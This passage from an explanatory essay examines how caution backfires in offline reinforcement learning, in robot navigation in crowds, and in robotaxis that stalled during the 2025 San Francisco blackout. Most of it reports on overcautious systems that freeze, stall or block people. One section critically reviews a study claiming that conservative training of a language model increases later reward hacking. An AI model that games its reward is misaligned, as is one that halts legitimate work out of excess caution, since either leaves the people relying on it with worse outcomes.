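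The practical advantage of pessimism is that the records need to cover only one good policy. Without it, the usual guarantees require data on every policy the learner might consider. Jiang and Xie give the example of a tree of choices in which every path is a separate policy. With two options at each of 20 steps, there are about a million paths, and however someone collects the data, at least one path will make up no more than a millionth of it. Che (2025) makes a similar point in *A Tutorial* about Go, where almost every position can come up under some policy.

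A pessimistic learner can also do better than the people in its data. If one driver is good on motorways and another in towns, the learner can combine their skills even if no driver did the whole journey well. This is possible because the guarantee depends on whether the data contain each situation and action. The learner cannot be relied on to find a manoeuvre that nobody tried.

*On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2021) shows that these results are not unique to pessimism. It studies rules that score each option by its average plus α/√n, where a negative α is pessimistic, zero takes the averages at face value and a positive α is optimistic. Every such rule has nearly the best possible worst-case loss over a wide range of α on both sides of zero. The least-tried option determines the worst case, and it can lead any of these rules to a poor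 choice.

Xiao and colleagues prove that for any rule there is some problem on which it loses many times more than another reasonable rule would, and that this ratio can grow without limit as the amount of data increases. Which rule does better depends on which options the behaviour policy tried. If it tried good options often and ignored the bad ones, a pessimistic rule picks a good option, while an optimistic rule picks an untested bad one. The optimistic rule does better when the policy tried only bad options, because it picks a better untested option and the pessimistic rule picks one of the bad ones.

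Xiao and colleagues compared pessimism and optimism in simulations with 100 options. Pessimism did best when the behaviour policy had mostly used the best or tenth-best option, and optimism did best when the policy had rarely tried the good ones. They also give a reason to lean towards pessimism. It usually has the better guarantee if chance decides which options have plenty of data. With ten options, five of them well tested, it has the better guarantee at least 99.6% of the time. In practice, though, the behaviour policy decides which options have plenty of data. A poor policy keeps choosing poor options, so when a learner most needs to depart from the policy, the data mostly cover poor options.

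The theorems do not show that optimism would be a sensible policy for a hospital. They assume average rewards between 0 and 1, which limits how bad an untested option can be, and they measure average loss. A drug that might kill the patient falls outside that assumption unless the reward scale accounts for the patient's death.

### Setting the penalty without a trial

The penalty size that the theory recommends is also often too large to be useful. In the linear case, the multiplier that Jin and colleagues use grows with the number of features and the number of steps. With ten features, 20 steps, a reward of at most 1 per step, 10,000 recorded episodes and 95% confidence, the penalty for a typical recorded action is about 27 if an unspecified constant in the formula is set to 1. No policy can earn more than 20 in total. The algorithm replaces negative scores with zero, so essentially every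 action ties at zero, and the planner is paralysed in the sense that its choice among them is arbitrary.

A smaller multiplier breaks the tie, but the guarantee no longer holds, and results can depend heavily on the multiplier chosen. *Optimizing Pessimism in Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (2022), a paper on learning sequences of medical treatments from past data, found that pessimistic value iteration was highly sensitive to it on a toy problem. With neural networks, nobody has a reliable way to compute a valid penalty for each action. According to Jiang and Xie, a common substitute is to treat the network's last layer as if it were a fixed set of features and apply the linear formula, which also breaks the guarantee.

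A learner restricted to old records can't try several settings and keep the best, because it can't run the resulting policies. It can only estimate how they would have done. One method, importance sampling, gives more weight to recorded episodes that the new policy would have been likely to produce. If the behaviour policy chose at random between two actions for 20 steps, only about one episode in a million matches any fixed plan. Other estimators need far less data, but they have their own settings, which Jiang and Xie note would then go untuned.

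Researchers who work with simulated robots can solve this problem by testing in the simulator. A hospital can't, so someone there has to pick the constant by judgement. An operator who wants the learner to choose B can simply lower c from 2 to 1, without running any new trials. Steier advises first checking how well the data cover the proposed policy, and holding the policy back until more data arrive if coverage is poor, but this is sound only where current practice is tolerable.

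### From strong to mild pessimism, 2020 to 2023

After Conservative Q-Learning, several groups looked for ways to use less pessimism. In 2022, Lyu and colleagues proposed Mildly Conservative Q-Learning, which gives unseen actions a target just below the score of the best recorded action. If the best recorded action scores 0.6, an unseen one gets slightly less than 0.6, whereas Conservative Q-Learning might push it far below zero. Both methods choose the recorded action in that state. But a neural network uses the same parameters for all its scores, so pushing one score far down can also lower the scores of similar actions that should be higher. Lyu and colleagues concluded that some conservatism is necessary but should be as mild as possible.

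Another problem appeared when pessimistic learners continued training in the real environment. Suppose a learner's usual action earns 0.8 but has a pessimistic score of 0.2. The learner tries a worse action, observes that it earns 0.4, and switches to it because 0.4 is more than 0.2. Performance drops just as the learner starts to get real feedback, and recovers only once the learner has corrected its old scores. Cal-QL (Nakamoto et al., 2023) prevents training from pushing scores below the value of a reference policy, usually the behaviour policy. If that policy earns 0.6, the usual action keeps a score of at least 0.6, so the learner does not switch to the action that earns 0.4.

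Also in 2023, Li and colleagues reported an unintended benefit of pessimism. They trained offline learners on standard datasets with deliberately wrong rewards, such as all zeros or the true rewards with the sign reversed, and many of the learners still behaved well. They called this a "survival instinct." For example, a set of walking recordings may contain little except upright walking, because each recording stops when the robot falls. A learner that avoids unrecorded situations will then avoid falling, whatever its rewards are.

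This protects against a badly specified reward, but it also means that a correct reward has little influence on what the learner does. If a designer adds a fine for speeding to the driver logs, the learner may still drive at 70 because none of the logs shows anyone driving more slowly.

### Uneven pessimism

Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026), in *Generalization in offline RL*, argue that the structure of pessimism matters more than its amount, at least for learners that face situations they did not train on. If a robot arm has thousands of recordings of reaching for a cup from the left and only a few from the right, a penalty based on the number of recordings will be light on the left and heavy on the right, although the two tasks are mirror images. The learner then treats the two sides differently only because of how the data was collected.

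A very wide neural network that learns from a given set of pessimistic scores can provably perform optimally in new situations, however large the underestimates are, if the scores respect the symmetries of the task and the right actions still score far enough above the wrong ones. If the scores break the symmetries, even mild pessimism provably fails in some cases where far heavier, symmetric pessimism succeeds.

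The test used a simulated arm with a shoulder and an elbow. The shoulder could be anywhere on a circle, and the hand had to reach the centre. The network trained on four shoulder positions a quarter-turn apart and was then tested on other positions. The table gives the average return from the new positions over 50 runs, where 1.0 is the best average return in training.

| Largest underestimate of a score | Symmetric pessimism | Asymmetric pessimism |
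|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.23 |

More pessimism helped in the symmetric case, probably because it separated the right actions more clearly from the wrong ones, but it hurt in the asymmetric case. Part of the last drop was unrelated to new positions, since the return from the training positions had also fallen to 0.51.

Weltevrede and colleagues supplied the scores themselves in this test, but they also trained complete offline learners on recordings from a single shoulder position. With poor-quality recordings, Implicit Q-Learning had a return of only 0.32 from new positions. Adding rotated copies of the recordings raised this to 0.61, and requiring the policy to give the same output for the original and rotated views raised it to 0.85. With expert recordings, the same requirement raised the return from 0.49 to 0.98.

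This is the same kind of remedy as structured uncertainty in robust control, and it has the same weakness: someone has to know the symmetry in advance. For example, gravity makes up and down different for an arm that lifts weights, so a designer who assumed they were interchangeable would teach the arm something false. The experiments cover one simple task, and they do not refute Lyu and colleagues, who wrote about unseen actions in a familiar environment.

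### Does caution in training cause trouble later?

*Pessimism's Paradox*, a 2026 paper by Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, makes a stronger claim about language models.

Some researchers argue that conservative offline training can make a model more prone to reward hacking afterwards, meaning that it earns a higher reward without getting better at the task.

Sahoo and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model with 14 billion parameters, on pairs of better and worse answers. A coefficient, β, set how strongly the model had to stay close to its starting version. They then trained each resulting model further on school mathematics problems, using a reward from three smaller models that predicted how good an answer was. They separately checked how many answers were correct. They measured damage by adding up how far the predicted reward exceeded real accuracy,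 after rescaling both by their starting values. The total was 31.1 at the lowest β, 43.0 at the middle one and 145.8 at the highest.

This is weak evidence. Three numbers fall into increasing order by chance one time in six. The same β also set the strength of a penalty in the later training, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the offline stage. The predicted reward was mostly below real accuracy, at one point by a rescaled gap of three million in the lowest-β run, and the damage measure excludes those periods.

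The proposed explanation also has problems. Sahoo and colleagues suggest that a high β makes the model's answers less varied, which leaves later training fewer ways to improve them. But the measured randomness of the models' word choices was nearly the same at all three levels of β, and the derivation in the paper's appendix implies that randomness rises with β. The researchers acknowledge that the study needs more values of β and more models. Until someone runs that larger study, the result justifies testing conservative models after further training, but not training them less conservatively.

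### When less pessimism fails

*Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives better evidence on when pessimism helps. Its method, HiP3, learns a simulator from the records and trains a pool of policies in it, some mainly to seek high predicted reward and others mainly to avoid uncertain predictions. In a direct comparison, the most pessimistic policy did best when the real task matched the records, and the most optimistic did best when the task had changed. The same pattern appeared in four other settings.

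HiP3 therefore postpones the choice until it can act in the real environment. There it tries out the candidates, keeps the best few and picks one of them at each step according to the current state and the rewards so far. The researchers compared it with Cal-QL and other methods on three simulated robots that run or hop. Every method in the table below was trained online for a further 100,000 steps. A score of 0 matches random behaviour and 100 matches an expert, and the table averages scores over the three robots. The changed tasks differed from those in the records in gravity, friction, noise and rewards.

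| Quality of the recorded behaviour | Cal-QL, same task | HiP3, same task | Cal-QL, changed task | HiP3, changed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 10 | 75 | 7 | 69 |
| Medium | 72 | 91 | 44 | 75 |
| Everything tried on the way to medium | 76 | 96 | 48 | 82 |
| Medium and expert mixed | 105 | 93 | 77 | 83 |

Cal-QL's results closely tracked the quality of the records. With random records, it scored far below MBPO, which learned from scratch in the same 100,000 steps and scored 72 on the original tasks and 59 on the changed ones. When the records included expert behaviour and the task was unchanged, Cal-QL beat both MBPO and the more exploratory method, the latter by about 12 points. There was little left to discover, so staying close to the data barely reduced Cal-QL's performance.

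These methods differ in more than their pessimism. HiP3 and MBPO both learn a simulator and Cal-QL doesn't. That probably accounts for some of the gap, since a simulator lets a learner get more out of each real step. HiP3 also benefited from trying its candidates on the real task before the 100,000 steps began, but when the researchers ranked the candidates using old data instead, the average on four of the changed tasks fell only from 82 to 78.

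The HiP3 paper reports that the method's scores still fall at the start of online training before they recover, which is the drop Cal-QL was meant to prevent. A simulated robot can fall over a few thousand times during this period without harming anyone. But if a hospital let a learner choose among optimistic and pessimistic treatment policies in the same way, some patients would get worse treatment than before during the early drop.

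Less pessimism is therefore safest where the learner can easily test its choices and undo the bad ones. Without such tests, a learner that lowers its penalty goes back to relying on its highest estimates, like the controller Ha and Schmidhuber trained inside a simulated video game.

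## Robots that freeze in crowds

A robot moving among people cannot undo a collision, so its designers have good reason to make it cautious. Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the robot*, described how this caution can lead to the freezing robot problem in crowds. Once the surroundings are complex enough, the planner classifies every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless detours, although a way through usually exists. In this form of paralysis, the fallback action is to stand still among moving people.

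### How two walkers fill a corridor

Suppose a robot is travelling down a corridor 4 m wide and two people are walking towards it, one centred 1 m from the left wall and the other 1 m from the right wall. The robot and the people are each 0.5 m wide. The people's sideways drift is unknown, so the planner allows for up to 0.25 m/s in either direction.

| Seconds ahead | Width each person might occupy | Space sure to be free between them | Space sure to be free beside each wall |
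|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 m | 1.5 m | 0.75 m |
| 1 | 1.0 m | 1.0 m | 0.5 m |
| 2 | 1.5 m | 0.5 m | 0.25 m |
| 3 | 2.0 m | 0 | 0 |

If the robot will meet the two people in three seconds, the planner finds the whole 4 m corridor blocked. But the people can't take up more than 1 m of its width. The other 3 m is split into at most three gaps, so one gap is always at least 1 m wide, twice what the robot needs. The planner can't tell in advance which gap that will be.

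Planning with feedback largely solves this version of the problem, because the robot can keep moving and choose a gap once it sees where the people are going. Trautman's doctoral thesis, *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (2013), reviews earlier attempts along these lines. Some researchers built more accurate models of how each person walks. Du Toit and Burdick stopped the predicted uncertainty from growing, reasoning that the robot would soon measure everyone's position again. Both approaches work if the crowd is sparse enough.

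### When perfect prediction is not enough

Now suppose four people are walking abreast down the same corridor, evenly spaced. They take up 2 m, and the remaining 2 m is split into five gaps of 0.4 m. The robot doesn't fit, even if the planner predicts everyone's path perfectly. It would fit if two neighbours each moved 5 cm aside. Pedestrians do this for one another constantly, but a planner doesn't account for it if its predictions of people don't depend on what the robot does.

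Trautman generalizes the argument by considering a planner that knows everyone's future path and treats those paths as fixed. As more people enter the same area, their paths fill it, and the robot's best route keeps getting worse. Uncertainty about the paths can only make it worse still. Predicting each person separately with more accuracy therefore lets the robot cope with a somewhat denser crowd, but it still freezes at some density.

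Adding a model in which people step aside doesn't stop a maximin planner from freezing, because its worst case is still the model in which they don't. To avoid freezing, the planner has to drop that model or start weighing models by probability. Either change gives up some protection against hitting a person who hasn't noticed the robot.

### Predicting the robot and the people together

The crudest way to include cooperation is to assume that everyone will give way to the robot, whatever path it takes. Trautman rejects this because a robot that acted as if it controlled the crowd would be "obnoxious" and possibly dangerous. The thesis instead treats the robot as one more member of the crowd and predicts everyone's paths together.

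The method is called interacting Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over whole curves, in this case the smooth paths that somebody might walk, and its settings come from recorded trajectories. The model starts with a separate distribution for the robot and for each person, then multiplies them together with a factor ψ that makes near-collisions improbable:

p(all paths | observations) ∝ ψ · Π p(path i | observations of i).

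The factor ψ is itself a product, with one term for every pair and every time step:

1 − α · exp(−d² / 2h²).

Here d is the distance between the two at that moment, h is roughly the closest that pedestrians come when passing, and α is slightly below 1. With α = 0.99, the term is about 0.99 at a distance of 3h, 0.4 at h and 0.01 at zero. A set of paths in which several people each change course slightly can therefore be more probable than one in which the robot alone makes a long detour.

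The program draws many sets of paths, weights each by ψ and uses the weighted sets to estimate the most probable joint outcome. The robot takes the first step of its own path in that outcome, and the program repeats the calculation about ten times a second. If somebody isn't making room, the new observations increasingly outweigh the assumption that they will, and the robot goes around them. Because the robot plans for the most probable outcome, it has no worst-case guarantee.

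### The cafeteria trials

Trautman tested the method at lunchtime in a dining hall at the California Institute of Technology. The robot had to travel 6 m at no more than 0.3 m/s while people crossed in front of it to get pizza and drinks. Overhead cameras tracked the crowd. *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, by Trautman, Ma and colleagues, reports on the 488 completed runs. A journal version followed in 2015.

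The trials compared two joint planners with a noncooperative planner, a reactive planner and human operators who drove the robot by remote control. The multi-goal joint planner also estimated which food station each person was heading for. The noncooperative planner made the same estimates but assumed that nobody would react to the robot. The reactive planner drove straight ahead at the highest speed it judged safe.

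Trautman walked behind the robot and stopped it when a collision seemed imminent, and the runs he stopped counted as unsafe. The joint planners did more of their runs in thin crowds, so the last column below shows the results recalculated from the counts in the thesis, as if all three planners had faced the noncooperative planner's mix of crowd densities.

| Planner | Runs | Unsafe | Unsafe, same mix of densities |
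|---|---|---|---|
| Noncooperative | 126 | 63% | 63% |
| Joint, single goal | 89 | 28% | 42% |
| Joint, multi-goal | 108 | 19% | 32% |

The thesis reports that the noncooperative planner was unsafe more than three times as often as the multi-goal joint planner. When both planners face the same mix of crowds, the ratio is about two, which is still a large benefit. Even the single-goal planner did better than the noncooperative one, although the noncooperative planner predicted individuals better.

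The noncooperative planner was unsafe partly because it was too cautious about people. It often made the robot creep along the edge of the room to avoid them, but the robot couldn't steer accurately enough to stay clear of the walls. In one run, the robot hit a wall while trying to make way for people. With the reactive planner, the robot barely moved in a dense crowd until people had gone, and it never completed a run with an average density above 0.55 people per square metre.

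None of the planners was reliably safe in the densest crowds. Above 0.8 people per square metre, the multi-goal planner was unsafe in all five runs and the noncooperative planner in 15 of 16. According to the thesis, the multi-goal planner "performs comparably with human teleoperators" at densities near 1, but this can refer only to travel time in the runs it finished. The human operators completed 85 runs without an emergency stop.

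The person who designed the planners also decided when to stop them, which is a weakness of the trials. Trautman acknowledges that having someone close behind the robot probably affected how people reacted to it. But at medium densities, 12 of the noncooperative planner's 16 runs were unsafe, compared with 2 of 13 for the multi-goal planner, and a difference that large is hard to attribute to one observer's judgement.

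### Standing still in the way

A robot that stops is still in the crowd and obstructs people, as a vehicle stopped in traffic does. Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues (2020) point out in *Frozone* that a frozen robot may halt or oscillate indefinitely, and that this can itself lead to a collision.

Trautman noticed that people couldn't tell whether a motionless robot was switched off or waiting for them. The multi-goal robot kept turning on the spot while it looked for a way through, which at least showed that it was working. One diner responded by moving around with it, always staying directly in front.

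### Avoiding the need for cooperation

Frozone is designed to prevent freezing in moderately dense crowds without relying on pedestrians to make room. It identifies the pedestrians whose movements could trap the robot, predicts their positions a short time ahead, and draws the smallest convex shape around those positions. If the robot is heading into that zone, it turns away early, by the smallest angle possible, and passes behind the nearest person where it can.

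In one simulated test, a pedestrian walked straight at the robot from 3 m away and stopped in front of it. The robot steered around the person when using the Frozone method, but with three other methods it halted and then oscillated for more than 15 seconds. Sathyamoorthy and colleagues report over 80% less freezing with Frozone than with earlier methods, though they measured this with only one pedestrian at a time.

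Above 1 person per square metre, Frozone switches to a learned policy. Sathyamoorthy and colleagues describe policies of this kind as modelling cooperation implicitly, so the assumption that people will cooperate returns in the crowds where freezing is hardest to prevent. They concede that their method cannot eliminate freezing without human cooperation.

The reason to avoid assuming that people will yield, where possible, is that a robot can appear to navigate well when people are getting out of its way. *Real Time Crowd Navigation from First Principles of Probability Theory* (Trautman and Patel, 2020) found that simulated people yield too readily. One version of the paper's joint planner had no collisions in a popular crowd simulator but was unsafe in 17% of runs on recordings of real pedestrians. SARL, a learned planner that had no collisions in its developers' study, was also unsafe in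 17%.

In a separate test on 61 recorded walks, a more refined joint planner replaced one pedestrian in each recording. According to Trautman and Patel's poster on the same work, its closest approach to anyone averaged 0.55 m, compared with 0.89 m for the person it replaced. The comparison slightly disadvantages the planner, because the other people in each recording had made room for the original pedestrian's path. But it suggests that the planner took space a human would have left free.

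### Whether learned planners still freeze

Freezing was still a problem in 2026. *TASC* (2026), which covers service robots, describes it much as Trautman and Krause did and, like them, attributes it to planners that don't model how people make room. Many newer planners train in simulation, so they can learn cooperation without anyone writing it into a model.

Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *HiCrowd*, tested several planners on scenes from recordings of real pedestrians. In one version, simulated people started from the recorded positions and reacted to the robot. In the other, people followed their recorded paths whatever the robot did. Among these planners, CrowdAttn is learned, like SARL, ORCA is a formula that assumes each party does half the avoiding, and MPC is model predictive control aimed straight at the goal. The HiCrowd planner uses a learned policy to find a group going roughly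 the right way, and MPC to follow it.

| Planner | Collided, people react | Collided, people don't react | Time at a standstill, people react | Time at a standstill, people don't react |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiCrowd | 0% | 12% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| MPC | 0% | 9% | 1.0% | 5.6% |
| ORCA | 0% | 26% | 1.3% | 4.4% |
| CrowdAttn | 0% | 44% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| SARL | 0% | 71% | 5.1% | 1.4% |

When people stopped reacting, MPC and ORCA stood still more, while the two learned planners stood still less and collided far more often. Some of that drop is an artefact, since a collision ended the run, but less freezing doesn't mean that a planner has found a safe way through. Standstill time also doesn't capture robots that keep moving without making progress. With people who reacted, SARL and ORCA each ran out of time in more than a fifth of their runs.

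In a simulated scene with two opposing streams of pedestrians, a robot using CrowdAttn pressed people to give way. It drove into the oncoming stream and forced groups to split up, but still froze several times. One using HiCrowd joined the stream going its way, using space that people were already making for each other, and arrived soonest despite the detour. In 20 trials in a busy museum, Zhu and colleagues saw no collisions or freezing. However, the robot moved only while a supervisor held its handle, so visitors may have been making room for the supervisor.

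Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal (2026), in *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash*, tested much higher densities, though only in simulation. They trained a policy in a 3 m square with 11 to 16 pedestrians and tested it with up to 21, or 2.3 people per square metre. It stood still less than 1% of the time and reached the goal in over 99% of runs. With 21 pedestrians, it reached the goal without a collision in 86% of runs, compared with 75% for ORCA and 10% for SARL. ORCA stood still more as the crowd grew, even though it had everyone's exact position and speed.

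Even the best of these policies hit somebody in about one run in eight at the highest density. Zhang and colleagues note that a large penalty for collisions can teach a robot to freeze, so they added a smaller penalty for getting too close to people and reduced that penalty as the crowd thickened. With 21 pedestrians, the reduction raised the collision-free rate from 80% to 86%. However, the simulated pedestrians followed fixed rules, and real ones might not tolerate a robot that comes closer when they have the least room.

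One way to keep robots from relying on people to yield is to train them among people who never do. *Diffusion Policies for Short-Horizon Planning in Robot Crowd Navigation* (2026) describes tests with 20 simulated people who avoid each other but ignore the robot, so the robot gains nothing by pushing through. Such tests expose aggression, but they also penalise a robot for using a gap that real people would have opened. Zhu and colleagues tested both with people who yield and with people who don't, which distinguishes aggression from reasonable use of such gaps.

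A robot with several places to visit can sometimes avoid the crowd. *Congestion-Aware Robot Tour Planning in Crowded Environments* (Bernagozzi, Street and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that predicts where people will walk, plans the robot's tour around the congestion, and replans as new people appear. Nobody has to make room for the robot, but this works only if it can take another route or visit later. A robot that has to cross a packed lobby at noon still needs people to step aside.

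## Robotaxis that stop in the road

A robotaxi, or driverless taxi, can block a street much as a frozen robot blocks a crowd, and the people stuck behind it may include an ambulance crew. No public evidence shows that any robotaxi company uses a formal worst-case planner, so these cars are evidence about fallback actions rather than the maximin rule itself. Their software stops, asks a human for help or pulls over when it has no better option, and the companies have had to change it when those actions turned out badly.

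### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 PG&E customers, nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, programs its cars to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also sends a "confirmation check" to Waymo's remote staff and waits at the junction for an answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, posted three days later, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in these checks created a backlog. Waymo had introduced the checks "out of an abundance of caution" in its early days, and they had worked well in smaller outages.

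At a conference held by the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi services, Waymo's representative refused to say how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets (Axios, *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*, 2026). Three weeks later, Waymo (2026) disclosed the figures in a filing. 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m., and they made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the commission's definition of being unable to proceed without outside help. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the car in the rest.

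Waymo pointed out that some of these stops had other causes, such as congestion. Even if all of them had happened at dark lights, more than three-quarters of the 7,000 crossings would have involved no stop that long. The cars could mostly handle dark lights, but too many of them needed help at the same time.

According to Waymo's timeline, its cars had no notable difficulty for the first few hours. Requests began to far exceed their usual volume at about 5 p.m., and the company suspended the service at about 5:55. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. That seems partly right, since a company can stop sending cars into a blackout. But the design also contributed, because the software was written on the assumption that someone would always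 answer its requests.

### When every car asks at once

Cohen and Hutter's agent could ask a mentor for help at every step. A company with thousands of cars can come close to that with a small staff, as long as the cars' requests for help are rare and unrelated. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000. The calculation below uses those two figures, which date from February 2026, and all its other inputs are invented for illustration.

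Suppose each car needs help once an hour and each answer takes a minute. The fleet then sends about 50 requests a minute, which keeps 50 of the 70 agents busy. Because the cars need help independently of one another, the number of requests typically varies by only about 7 (the square root of 50) from one minute to the next. With 20 spare agents, fewer than one request in 100 has to wait.

Now the power fails around 800 of the cars, and each sends a request after every 4 minutes of driving. We assume that the agents stop all other work to help.

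| Situation | Agents | Agents needed to avoid a queue | Cars standing at any moment | Typical wait for an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal day, 3,000 cars | 70 | About 50 | About 50 | Almost none |
| Blackout, 800 cars | 70 | 160 | 520 | 6.4 minutes |
| Blackout, staff doubled | 140 | 160 | 240 | 0.7 minutes |
| Blackout, cars ask a tenth as often | 70 | About 20 | About 20 | Almost none |

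With 70 agents, staff clear 70 requests a minute, so 70 × 4 = 280 cars are driving at any moment and the other 520 are standing still. The queue stops growing only because a car already waiting can't send another request. Doubling the staff would still leave 240 cars standing, but if each car sent requests a tenth as often, the queue would disappear with no extra staff.

The real queue was much milder. Waymo's 829 cars averaged about two long stops each over 11 hours, far fewer than the calculation would produce. The weakness is the same, though. A staffing level that assumes cars become uncertain independently is a poor guide to the staff needed on a day when one cause makes them all uncertain, just as one weather front made all 20 legs of the drone's flight gusty.

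The calculation also treats every answer as equally useful, but some answers are less useful when cars block each other. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith noted in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some of the stalled robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. If a car at the back of a jam gets its answer first, it still can't move, and the agent has wasted a minute. Somebody has to decide which car to free first, and Smith doubts that a system built to treat each car as independent can do this well. He also considered whether the cars had rejected advice from staff, but Waymo's account suggests that the backlog was the cause.

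Smith has a more basic objection to stopping as a fallback. Engineers use the term "minimal risk condition" for the state that an automated car should reach when it can't finish its trip, and Smith has argued for years that the industry's standard needs a minimum requirement for what counts as one. In his view, a car that pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not arguably belongs in a lower class of automation, one that relies on a person to take over. If a stopped car is safe only once a remote worker has helped it to move, then the worker is the real fallback, and the company needs enough workers for the day when the most cars need help.

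### Blocked ambulances and fire crews

At least three Waymo cars that stopped during the blackout directly hindered emergency services, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), which summarised evidence that city officials gave at a hearing in March 2026. The cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the outage. SFCTA also reported that Waymo cars had to be retrieved manually in at least 63 instances, and that the city's first responders moved at least two of them.

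City staff also had trouble reaching Waymo. Mary Ellen Carroll, head of the city's Department of Emergency Management, told the hearing that her staff had called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and that one of them had spent 53 minutes on hold, according to The Voice of San Francisco. The hotline was overloaded for much the same reason as the confirmation checks, because a surge of calls for help reached a service sized for ordinary days. The hotline's staff were supposed to deal with the cars whose own requests had failed. Mayor Daniel Lurie finally telephoned Waymo's chief executive to get the cars off the road, as he recounted in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

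None of this would appear in the safety figure that Waymo usually gives. At the hearing, its representative cited 88% fewer serious-injury crashes in San Francisco than human drivers have. If the figure holds up, that is a large benefit and an argument for having more of these cars. But a stationary car that delays an ambulance has not crashed, so it would get a perfect score on a collision statistic, as a guardrail that refused everything did in the exploding bandit experiment.

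The commission's count of long stops partly fills this gap. San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA, had earlier objected that the commission let Waymo operate without requiring it to report how often its cars interfered with traffic. The commission adopted its definition of a "stoppage event" in 2024. The count includes only the number of stops lasting two minutes or more, so a three-minute stop in a side street counts the same as a 40-minute stop in front of an ambulance. When city supervisors asked Waymo how long stalled cars had obstructed traffic in December, the company declined to tell them.

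### Crossing "more decisively"

Waymo responded mostly by reducing how often its cars contact remote staff. It updated the fleet so that cars receive information about regional power cuts and can cross dark junctions "more decisively." By March, it could also remove the requirement for cars to contact remote staff at dark lights during a region-wide outage, according to Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, in Wang (2026), *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. Waymo also set up an alert for sudden increases in requests to remote staff, so that it can react sooner.

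Reducing the number of questions shortens the queue, and part of the reduction is justified. A car that sees no light at a junction might be facing a power cut, or it might have misread a working signal. A reliable report that the whole district has no electricity makes a misreading unlikely. Ignoring that possibility is then like excluding combinations of errors that cannot occur, and very different from lowering the pump planner's threshold to get repairs going again, as the operator does.

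However, a car can detect that the power is out and still misjudge whether the junction is clear or whether the driver on the left will wait. If the remote staff were also catching those mistakes, the update removed a safeguard. Its importance depends on how often staff told a car at a dark light not to go. If they almost never did, the check was pure overconservatism and Waymo was right to drop it. If they did so even once in a few hundred crossings, then 7,000 crossings a day would include many that someone should have stopped. Waymo did not give this number in its public explanations of the update.

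The staff's answers can also be unsafe. Waymo describes them as advice that the car can reject, and every company that Senator Ed Markey questioned in early 2026 said its cars would ignore dangerous advice. Markey's office reports that a federal investigation of a Waymo incident casts doubt on that claim.

City officials could press Waymo but not order it to do anything, because the state regulates robotaxis. At the March hearing, they asked for more staff and a dependable line of communication. Supervisor Bilal Mahmood contrasted the 30-second response that a new state law requires with the 50 minutes that city staff had spent on hold. Waymo apologised and promised more training for its hotline staff and a way of ranking urgent problems. Its manager for incident response said the company had not cancelled every trip in December because its protocol is to get riders to their destinations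 safely. That aim is reasonable, since taking cars out of service at every brief power cut would strand a lot of people.

The next large failure had a different cause. On 4 July 2026, more than 100,000 people came to San Francisco for the fireworks, and Waymo cars got stuck in the resulting gridlock. Some idled until their batteries were flat and then blocked traffic for hours, according to *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026). Unlike the robot parked in the warehouse aisle, an electric car stuck in traffic can't wait all night, because its computers drain the battery. Once the battery is flat, the car can't pull over even after someone answers its request.

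Lurie then asked the state for new standards. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026), his letter cited accounts that the manual overrides meant for police and firefighters had not worked as designed. He wanted a working override and proof that the cars could cope with large incidents. The city's transit agency shared the blame for that night and apologised for half-mile bus queues. Smith, the law professor, told ABC7 that keeping the cars away from big events might work in the short term, but that people such as hospital technicians would still have to get to work.

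### The Cruise collision of 2023

Pulling over can get a stopped car out of traffic, but the manoeuvre can also be dangerous. During the blackout, Waymo directed its fleet to pull over and park until it could return the cars to their depots. Two years earlier, a robotaxi had seriously injured a woman in the same city while pulling over.

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman who was crossing the street, and the impact threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet (6 m) at up to 7.7 mph.

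Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the firm published its report in January 2024 with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Exponent found that the car's software had failed to track the woman's position and had wrongly classified the impact as a side collision, to which it was designed to respond by getting the car out of traffic. One camera had her legs in view, but the software didn't identify them as belonging to a person. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without checking.

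The car moved as a precaution, to stop obstructing the road, but its software had assessed the situation incorrectly. A worst-case planner would have stayed put if its uncertainty set had included a model in which somebody was lying under the car, but without that model, being more pessimistic about the others would not have helped.

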